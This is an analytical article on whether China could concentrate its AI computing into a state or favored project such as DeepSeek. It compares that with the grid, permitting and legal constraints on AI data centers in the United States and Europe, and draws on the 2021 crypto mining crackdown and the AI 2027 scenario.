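Beijing could turn DeepSeek into a national project more easily than any other private lab. DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan in June 2026 and about 105.5 billion ($15.8 billion) in October. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* found some of China's most powerful state institutions among the investors. State investors supplied 27% of the second round, up from 2% of the first, according to a summary of that report by the Chinese news site ifeng. The state investors include China Mobile, China Telecom and China Life.

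This is much less than control. The partnership that holds the second-round investors' shares owns 17.3% of DeepSeek, as Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* reports from company records. If state investors own 27% of that partnership, their share of DeepSeek is

0.27 × 17.3% ≈ 4.7%.

The first round adds very little. The national AI fund, the investor closest to central policy, put in 1 billion yuan in each round, while Tencent put in 10 billion.

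DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has also limited investors' influence. Investors in the first funding round had to put their money into a limited partnership that Liang manages, according to The Business Times' *China's DeepSeek closes over 50 billion yuan funding with unusual deal structure* (2026). Limited partners usually have little say in how a company is run. Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang led the round himself, which protected his control, and repeatedly told investors he was still pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work.

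However, the size of a shareholding understates Beijing's influence. In 2021 a state-backed company bought just 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received one of its three board seats. Officials can also use licenses, investigations and the party committees inside large firms to pressure companies that have no state shareholders. The rise from 2% to 27% may well mean that state institutions want a closer relationship with DeepSeek, but they could equally have wanted a share of China's most famous AI company, as Tencent and nearly 30 other investors did.

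### How Beijing could favor one project

The simplest method would be to reserve space in the hubs. Officials could tell the state-owned carriers to give a project their next buildings, and use the 2024 fast track for nationally important computing to speed up its approvals. Taking over a whole cluster would provide less computing than its size suggests. Even if all of Zhongwei's 283,100 petaflops were AI computing at 16-bit precision, they would equal about 286,000 H100s, a quarter of Colossus 2. Zhongwei's 4,900 corporate customers would also have to go elsewhere.

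Controlling who gets new chips would be far more powerful. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, is state-owned, and Huawei would find it hard to refuse a direct order from the central government. Suppose Beijing gave one project 80% of Huawei's 2026 output and also admitted the 600,000 Nvidia H200s it has been keeping out. The project would get

0.8 × 880,000 + 600,000 ≈ 1.3 million H100-equivalents,

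slightly more than Colossus 2 has. The chips would draw roughly 3 GW with cooling, about three times the load of the world's largest AI data center. Beijing's control of the power system would then be valuable, since no private lab could get that much power connected so quickly. But the project would first need the chips, and buyers such as DeepSeek already face waits of more than a year for the newest ones.

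The state would find it harder to allocate staff than chips. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) describes Chinese labs poaching one another's researchers, with ByteDance and Tencent offering millions. A ministry could order companies to lend engineers to a state project or share their methods with it. But it could not easily make those engineers work as hard as they do for their employers, and the best of them could try to leave the country before the order came.

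Provinces would also resist an order to give up chips, because some officials' careers depend on the local data center. Lin counts more than 30 provincial governments that back rival AI companies, often at odds with Beijing's priorities, and reports that Anhui cites regional competition in its AI plan as the reason for its spending. Beijing has the legal power to compel companies, but Lin argues that it struggles to coordinate a market of 5,100 AI firms.

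Beijing could also take full ownership of a lab or withhold electricity from the lab's competitors. China has never nationalized a leading AI lab, but it has cut off power to a large computing industry.

### The 2021 closure of cryptocurrency mines

Bitcoin miners run specialized computers day and night to earn newly issued coins. In early 2021 China had about 45% of the world's bitcoin mining, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which tracks the industry. If the whole network was using about 120 TWh a year, Chinese miners were drawing

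120 TWh × 0.45 ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 6 GW,

about a third of the average load of all China's computing centers in 2025.

Officials closed most of the industry within a few months:

- **Around March 1:** Inner Mongolia, which had missed its national energy targets, proposed closing all its mines by the end of April.
- **May 21:** A State Council committee led by Vice Premier Liu He called for a crackdown on bitcoin mining and trading.
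- **June 9:** Officials in Changji, part of Xinjiang, ordered the mines in a large industrial zone to stop the same day.
- **June 18:** Sichuan's planners told power companies to cut off 26 suspected mines within two days.
- **September 24:** The NDRC and ten other bodies published national rules that banned new mines and required local governments to phase out old ones.

The Sichuan deadline came 30 days after Liu's committee meeting. Computing power on the global bitcoin network roughly halved between mid-May and early July. The provinces acted first and the detailed national rules came three months later, so Beijing did not need a finished legal framework to stop the mining machines.

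The September rules show several ways Chinese officials can use electricity against an industry. They barred cryptocurrency mines from buying power on the market, prohibited companies from running mines under the name of data centers, and added at least 0.30 yuan per kilowatt-hour to the price mines pay. A 0.30 yuan surcharge would raise the price by 75% for a data center in western China that pays 0.4 yuan.

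Even so, some mining survived. In Cambridge's data, China's share of the world total was zero in July and August 2021, but 22% in September and 21% the following January. Miners had probably been hiding their locations and using power that officials did not monitor closely. Reuters reported in November 2025 that China's share was back to about 14%, as miners used cheap electricity in places like Xinjiang that could not send all of it elsewhere.

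Private AI companies would find it harder to hide their data centers than cryptocurrency miners in Sichuan did. The data centers have been through energy reviews, and grid companies know where the large ones connect, so a dispatcher could disconnect a ByteDance campus faster than inspectors found the Sichuan mines.

Cutting power to private AI labs would also hurt Beijing much more than cutting off cryptocurrency miners did. Officials considered mining wasteful and financially dangerous, and few Chinese businesses depended on it. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent run services that hundreds of millions of people use every day, and they also run the models that Beijing wants factories and hospitals to adopt.

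Cutting off a rival's electricity would also do little for a state project that is short of chips. If Beijing disconnected 100,000 of a private company's chips, the company could no longer use them, but the state project would have no more chips than before. To use them, the government would have to seize the chips or force the company to run the project's jobs, and in both cases it would want to leave the power on. Although the mining closure is good evidence that Beijing can destroy a computing industry quickly, it is poor evidence that Beijing can take one over.

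### The scenario in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known account of how China might concentrate its AI effort. It is a fictional month-by-month story of a race to superhuman AI, published on April 3, 2025 as a serious forecast. In the passage on China, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, the country's leader has long preferred manufacturing to software, but in mid-2026 he changes his mind and begins to nationalize AI research.

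In the scenario, companies first share ideas, then models and data centers, and after about a year the best researchers have joined a collective led by "DeepCent", an invented company that stands for labs such as DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba. The government builds a secure zone for the collective at the Tianwan nuclear plant on the coast of Jiangsu. The collective uses almost half of China's AI computing, and more than 80% of new chips go to the zone. The zone has enough power for the largest cluster in the world but needs at least another year to get the chips to fill it.

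| Assumption in *AI 2027* for mid-2026 | Situation by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| China has 12% of the world's AI computing | About 10%, or 14% with computing rented abroad |
| China has 3 million H100-equivalents | About 2 million, plus 1 million rented abroad |
| A year of Huawei chips equals 800,000 H100s | About 880,000 in 2026 |
| China legally imports about 1 million AI chips in a year | Beijing is holding back about 600,000 H200s |
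| The government starts to nationalize AI research | No public sign of it |
| One site gets over 80% of new chips | Many companies compete for them |

The hardware forecasts were very close, but the political forecasts have not come true so far. The clearest difference from the forecasts is Beijing's refusal to let in H200 chips, because a government that put AGI above everything else would take all the chips it could get.

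The scenario may also underestimate the electricity such a zone would need. By early 2027 it has 2 million H100-equivalents and draws 2 GW. At the efficiency of Huawei's Horinger campus, the same computing would need

2,000,000 × 2.1 kW × 1.2 ≈ 5 GW.

Tianwan's first six reactors have a combined capacity of about 6.6 GW, so the zone would take three-quarters of that power from a province with heavy demand of its own. Using smuggled Nvidia chips would reduce that share. Under current siting rules, planners would be more likely to choose a western hub.

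FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (April 2026) found that many predictions about American labs and the US government were close to reality, but that China was "noticeably absent". FutureSearch, which had worked on the original timeline forecasts, took this absence as evidence against China having a major role.

It is still a little early to call the nationalization forecast wrong. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's co-authors, calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable AI progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario's Chinese leader acts about 15 months after its publication. At 65% of the pace, that moment would come after

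15 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 23 months,

or in March 2027. Political decisions need not follow the pace of AI progress, but a leader who acts only when the technology alarms him would act later if it improved more slowly.

A secret project is also possible. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* imagines several futures for a Chinese equivalent of Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model with exceptional hacking skills. In one of them, the model stays inside labs and ministries and outsiders hear only rumors. The government could probably hide a project with tens of thousands of chips in existing data centers. It would struggle to hide one that took 80% of Huawei's output, because other customers would notice the missing deliveries and satellite images would show the cooling equipment.

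### What concentration would gain and lose

The main argument for a single project is that China's computing is too divided for very large training runs. Suppose a project could use half of the country's 2 million H100-equivalents. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. At 35% utilization, a 100-day run would provide

1,000,000 × 989 trillion × 0.35 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10²⁷ operations.

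A pooled training run would use about 150 times the 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate GPT-4 took. A lab with 100,000 H100-equivalents could do only a tenth as much computing in the same time. Pooling would also save the computing that a dozen companies now use to train similar models, and let researchers share results they now keep from each other.

That calculation makes a state project look easier than it would be, because much of China's AI computing is busy serving users, and the chips are of many kinds in many places. In the *AI 2027* scenario, Chinese engineers solve this problem with the help of an advanced AI model that spies have stolen from an American lab. Without such help, a project would probably have to wait a year or more for enough new chips of one type.

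Concentrating chips in a single project would also weaken the system that produced China's best labs. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, and planners choosing a national champion in 2022 would almost certainly have picked a larger company. Gul points out that China stays near the frontier even if one or two developers fail badly, because it has dozens of capable ones. A single project that chose the wrong technical approach could waste a year of the country's chips.

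Lin describes how competition has led to price wars that destroy profits across the industry, from ByteDance's 99% price cut in 2024 to DeepSeek's permanent 75% cut in May 2026. A state project would not have to cut prices, and its researchers could work on problems with no immediate benefit. But low prices have also forced Chinese labs to become efficient, which China needs because it is short of chips.

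If Beijing took chips away from private labs, the greatest loss might be the revenue those chips earn. Alibaba's capital spending of 50.5 billion yuan in a single quarter of 2026 was about twice what Chinese state computing projects spent in all of 2024, and Beijing would have to replace that investment from its own budget. Xinhua reports that companies abroad are increasingly adopting open Chinese models because they are cheap and easy to install. Many of these companies would hesitate to depend on a model from a Chinese government project, and they might leave.

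Beijing could avoid some of these losses by favoring a private lab without nationalizing it. It could, for example, give DeepSeek first claim on Huawei's new chips and a site with a finished substation, while letting Alibaba and ByteDance keep the computers they already have. China Mobile and China Telecom, which own shares in DeepSeek, could provide the buildings. Companies that rent their computing, such as Moonshot, would have to compete for the remaining chips.

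## What the United States and Europe can do to match it

American companies have built the world's largest AI data centers, although American officials, like European ones, have less control over sites and grid connections than Chinese officials do. Weak central control has evidently handicapped these companies less than one would expect from the power argument's last premise, that Western governments could not give a project of their own the help that Beijing could give DeepSeek.

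### Who can say no

| Step | China | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a site | Energy-saving reviewers, under national siting rules | County and town boards; sometimes voters | Municipal planners; some national governments |
| Getting land | City and provincial governments, within Beijing's quotas | Private owners; zoning boards | Private owners; municipal planners |
| Building lines | NDRC, NEA and provincial energy authorities | State utility commissions; landowners, through the courts | National permitting authorities; courts |
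| Connecting | Provincial grid company | Utility and regional grid operator, under state and federal regulators | National or local grid operator, under a national regulator |
| Deciding who is served first | Local governments, under NDRC rules | Grid operators and state regulators, mostly in order of application | Grid operators and national regulators, mostly in order of application |

A Chinese project needs about as many approvals as an American one, but nearly everyone who grants them in China answers to the same party leadership, which can settle a dispute if it cares enough about the project. An American president cannot dismiss a county board, and the European Commission does not control a Dutch grid operator's waiting list.

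Waiting times reflect this, although the available figures measure different things. *Moving bits instead of watts* (Qu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is the source for the Virginian and British figures below. The figure for the main European hubs is a 2025 estimate by the energy think tank Ember.

| Place | Time | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| China | 3-5 years | Building a substation of 220 kV or more |
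| Northern Virginia | 5-7 years | Waiting for a connection |
| Main European hubs, such as Frankfurt and Amsterdam | 7-10 years on average | Waiting for a connection |
| United Kingdom, outside the EU | More than 10 years | Reported waits in the queue |

For a large campus in a crowded district, China's lead over Northern Virginia may be only about two years, or longer if planners started the substation early.

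Power lines take four to eight years to build in advanced economies, according to the International Energy Agency, and Yew and Wen report that waits for critical grid components have doubled in three years. The United States also imports many of its transformers, some of them from China. An American company can finish a large data center in 18 to 24 months, according to the Belfer Center's *Data Centers and Large-Scale Electric Growth*, while a high-voltage upgrade takes seven to ten years.

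### Virginia and Texas

Virginia has nearly 600 data centers, more than any other state, and divides authority over them among several levels of government. Counties decide where companies may build them. The State Corporation Commission sets their electricity rates, and PJM, the grid operator for 13 states and Washington, D.C., plans regional transmission lines. Loudoun County, which once approved most data centers automatically, now reviews each one. State legislators passed a bill to set common standards, but the governor vetoed it.

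The state commission did agree on a way to deal with developers who ask for more power than they use. From early 2027, customers of Dominion, the main utility, with at least 25 MW of demand will sign 14-year contracts. While a center is ramping up, it must pay for at least 60% of the generating capacity and 85% of the grid capacity it requested. A 300 MW campus that drew only 90 MW, as one in northwestern China might, would still pay for

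0.60 × 300 MW = 180 MW of generation and 0.85 × 300 MW = 255 MW of grid capacity.

This gives developers a reason to make honest forecasts, and it protects households if a project fails.

Texas can act faster because most of the state is on its own grid, ERCOT, which has few links to the rest of the country, so one legislature and one utility commission can change the rules. ERCOT also connects new projects first and manages the congestion afterward, and developers often cite this as their reason for choosing Texas. If the existing lines can't carry a data center's full load, ERCOT may let it start with part of that load and add the rest after the upgrades.

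A 2025 Texas law, SB6, makes developers disclose duplicate applications and lets the commission charge them for studies. It also requires large customers to be able to cut their use in an emergency. But demand is testing this system too. By December 2025 ERCOT was tracking 226 GW of requests from large customers, up from 63 GW a year earlier. Its peak demand in 2024 was 84 GW, so the requests came to

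226 ÷ 84 ≈ 2.7 times the peak.

Many of these projects will never be built, because developers apply in several places for a single data center. PJM has the same problem. It had planned an emergency purchase of 6,800 MW of generating capacity, but utilities have since lowered their forecasts for large customers. The purchase could shrink to 630 MW, according to analysts cited in Howland's *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (2026). This drop of more than 90% suggests that planners had counted many speculative projects as real demand.

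### Federal regulators and local voters

Washington has tried to connect large electricity customers to the grid faster. In October 2025 the energy secretary asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate power markets, to consider new rules for these customers. In June 2026 FERC ordered the regional grid operators to fix their rules. The order was less than the Trump administration wanted, according to *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026).

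PJM next sought permission to cut power to large customers during shortages if they had not brought new generation to match their demand. FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9 because the plan intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory, as Howland reported in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (2026). In China, local governments can order such cuts under a national rule.

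In November, PJM proposed studying new power plants and large customers together in a single one-year review, according to Howland's *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026). Under the present process, a developer that misses a deadline can face a long delay. Oklo, a nuclear company, said that missing one study cycle would delay its 750 MW project in Virginia by at least 18 months, according to Howland's *FERC rejects Oklo complaint seeking to reinstate project* (2026). A faster study would help, but developers would still have to wait for transformers and lines.

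Voters are a newer obstacle. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and went against the industry in all but one, as Trapnell (2026) found in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Four Ohio communities banned data centers that use more than 25 MW, and five others banned data centers outright. A Wisconsin community will now hold a vote on any development over $450 million. The industry's one success was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

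The Ohio limits resemble China's 7.5 MW siting threshold, but Chinese planners also named places where large data centers should go. The Ohio voters were deciding only about their own towns.

*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that opponents won 77% of the vote overall and that citizens, not officials, started more than half of the measures. Utility bills and pollution were among the main complaints. These results bind only a few dozen communities, and a developer can usually find another town. Statewide limits would be much harder to avoid. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that the governors-elect of Georgia and Maine have called for or supported a pause in construction. Texas's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, asked the outgoing governor for a moratorium until legislators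 could pass restrictions. If she and the legislature imposed a moratorium, the United States would lose its fastest large market.

### What American companies built anyway

The largest American AI sites went up much faster than the grid connection queues would suggest. Most of the dates below come from the companies themselves, and the timelines end when the first computers were working, not when the whole campus was finished.

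| Site | Power supply | Time to first operation |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Memphis | Mobile gas turbines, then the grid as well | 4 months |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | Gas turbines across the state border; grid and batteries | Less than 10 months from buying the building |
| OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas | Grid and on-site gas plant | About 15 months from groundbreaking |
| Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana | Mainly the local utility | About 18 months from announcement |

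xAI saved time on both Memphis sites by moving into existing industrial buildings. Amazon instead found a utility in Indiana that could supply a very large campus. These companies were doing for themselves part of what China's hub list is meant to do.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) shows how quickly the capacity grew. The data centers that OpenAI rents had 0.2 GW of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Colossus 1 and 2 together had about 550,000 H100-equivalents by then, of which Colossus 1 accounted for roughly 300,000. Colossus 2 has since reached 1,112,000, so in less than a year it gained about

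1,112,000 − 250,000 = 862,000 H100-equivalents,

nearly as much computing as all the AI chips that Huawei is expected to make in 2026.

American companies can do this because they have far more money to spend. Epoch AI expects worldwide spending on AI chips and data centers to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026. If that spending is split the way installed computing is, about $720 billion would be in the United States and $100 billion in China. OpenAI alone planned to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, clearly more than Alibaba, one of China's richest technology companies, invests in everything. Alibaba's capital spending is about $30 billion a year at its third-quarter rate, though the two figures are not quite comparable because OpenAI mostly rents its computers and Alibaba buys them.

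Money also explains why companies build their own power plants. Suppose a gas plant costs $2.5 million per megawatt, a plausible recent price. Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2 is about $38 million per megawatt for the whole campus, so the plant adds around 7%. Spread over five years, a 1 GW campus costs about $7.6 billion a year, or $630 million a month. The gas plant would pay for itself if it brought the opening forward by

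$2.5 billion ÷ $630 million per month ≈ 4 months.

Fuel and maintenance would lengthen this somewhat, but a company facing a wait of several years would still be much better off. Private money and on-site generation have therefore done much of what central direction was supposed to do, at least for the richest companies.

They have done less for the grid as a whole. Howland's *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'* (2026) reports that PJM missed its target for reserve capacity, and the Belfer Center cites a PJM forecast that its reserve margin could fall to 5% by 2030 if developers finish few new plants. Many data centers with their own generators still count on the grid for backup, and someone has to pay for that capacity. Gas turbines are also in short supply, so companies that order now may wait years. The turbines at xAI's Memphis site also became a political problem. According to Mahoney, much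 of the national opposition began with Black-led groups in Memphis that fought the site's pollution.

### Federal land and European gigafactories

The US government offers private companies land and loans more often than it builds for itself. At Portsmouth, Ohio, where the government once enriched uranium, the Department of Energy is working with the Japanese investor SoftBank and the utility AEP Ohio on 10 GW of new generation and a data center. Ten gigawatts is nearly ten times the load of today's largest AI campus. The department's *Powering America's AI Future* also describes $26.5 billion in loans to two southern utilities for more than 16 GW of reliable generation. Both efforts resemble Chinese policy in that the state prepares the power and private companies do most of the computing.

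The European Commission plans AI gigafactories, large data centers that public and private investors would finance together. Its 2025 outline called for each gigafactory to have around 100,000 advanced AI chips. If they were Nvidia's B300s, one gigafactory would have about 250,000 H100-equivalents, less than a quarter of Colossus 2's total. It would need roughly 200 MW before cooling, which a strong regional grid can supply if the Commission and its partners choose the site well. The gigafactories would be useful for European researchers and companies, but one alone could not match the largest American labs.

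A government-run project in the United States could get some things that a private company could not:

- **Land without a zoning vote.** Local zoning generally does not bind the federal government on its own land. A town's ban on data centers would not stop a federal one at a national laboratory.
- **Priority for equipment.** The Defense Production Act lets the president put orders for national defense ahead of others, so a project that qualified could move to the front of the line for transformers and turbines.
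- **Public power.** The federal government owns the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which generates most of the electricity in Tennessee and parts of neighboring states. TVA's board has to approve very large new customers.

A private company could obtain the first two only if the government chose to support its project, as it has at Portsmouth. The federal government would have trouble paying for a campus alone. At $38 million per megawatt, a one-gigawatt campus would cost $38 billion, about three-quarters of the Department of Energy's yearly budget, and Congress would have to approve the money.

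Publicly sponsored data centers also face local opposition. Ruddock reports that residents of Ypsilanti Township, Michigan, are fighting a data center that the University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory want to build. Abdul El-Sayed, the state's new senator-elect, supported a moratorium there.

### Moving the computing across borders

Companies that can't get power at home can also build data centers abroad. In October 2026, Qu and colleagues, a team in Hong Kong and Tianjin, modeled a worldwide version of the idea behind East Data West Computing.

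Their model estimates building costs in more than 4,000 regions and includes over 240,000 high-voltage power lines. It then looks for the cheapest places to put the data centers that the world will need in 2030, with a penalty for any capacity that cannot get power. The researchers ran it for four levels of data center growth and nine climate policies. They assumed that a quarter of AI work, and a tenth of other computing, can move anywhere or wait. Another 5% of all computing must stay close to users. The rest can move if a request and its reply take no more than 100 milliseconds, including 5 milliseconds of processing. A round trip through fiber takes 0.010 milliseconds per kilometer, and the model makes routes 20% longer than a straight line, so the limit is

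95 ms ÷ (0.010 ms per km × 1.2) ≈ 7,900 km.

At 50 milliseconds, the distance limit would be about 3,750 km, which would still reach most of the continental United States from Virginia. The tighter limit left only about 3% more of the delayed capacity without power.

New power lines and on-site plants near the existing hubs would still leave 10% to 15% of the world's data center capacity waiting for power in 2030. Relocating data centers could bring more than 95% of that capacity online. In the low-growth case, construction would cost $9.60 per watt with relocation, compared with $17.70 with on-site generation. These figures exclude chips. For an AI campus that costs $38 per watt in total, the $8.10 saving would be about a fifth of the cost.

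The regions differ in how far they would have to send their computing. In the model, the United States accounts for 45% to 47% of all relocated capacity, the largest share, and sends most of it to Canada for hydropower and cold air. The Nordic countries take more than 60% of what Europe relocates in the low-growth case. In the high-growth case they start to run out of room, and more than 40% goes to the Middle East. China receives some capacity and can connect about 90% of it to the ordinary grid because it has added so many power plants and lines. Chinese planners can also move computing from Shanghai to Gansu without involving another government.

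An American or European state AI project could use only part of this freedom. The model leaves out data security and energy security, and few governments would want to train their most sensitive AI system in another country. A European project could go to Sweden or Finland and stay inside the EU. An American one would probably stay in the United States, where companies have already found sites in Texas and Indiana. The model also concentrates on costs and engineering, so land in a town that votes against data centers still counts as available.

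### What the law forbids and what governments have chosen

Under current American law, neither the president nor FERC can overrule an Ohio town that bans data centers on private land. FERC's October decision leaves the states to decide much of what happens to large customers in a shortage. A president also could not simply take over a private company's computers. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Harry Truman from seizing steel mills without authority from Congress, even though the country was at war in Korea.

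Congress could change much of this. It already lets FERC approve interstate gas pipelines over local objections, and it could probably write a similar law for power lines or for data centers of national importance. So far it has mostly left these decisions to states and towns. The federal government could also do more without a new law, such as by building a project on federal land in TVA's territory, where it owns both the site and the main power company. It has preferred to let private companies lead, and they have built so quickly that officials have had little reason to change that approach.

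The European Commission is weaker than Washington in this respect. It can help pay for a gigafactory, but it can't order a national grid operator to connect one or a city to provide the land. EU law also bars grid operators from discriminating between customers, and the Commission reviews large subsidies from national governments. A government would need a public-interest reason to put an AI project first. The Dutch regulator, for instance, lets hospitals and other essential users move ahead in the queue where the grid is congested.

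National governments have more room. Ireland's grid operator stopped accepting most new data centers around Dublin for several years, and regulators have since opened the way for centers that bring their own generation or storage. France has the most to work with, because the state owns EDF, which runs the country's nuclear plants. In 2024 France exported 89 TWh more electricity than it imported, an average of

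89 TWh ÷ 8,784 hours ≈ 10 GW.

Not all of that electricity is available on a cold winter evening, and foreign customers already buy it. But EDF has offered data center developers land near its power plants, and the French government could reserve one of these sites for a public project. Securing a gigawatt of power would probably take the government less time than finding the $38 billion for a campus that would use it.
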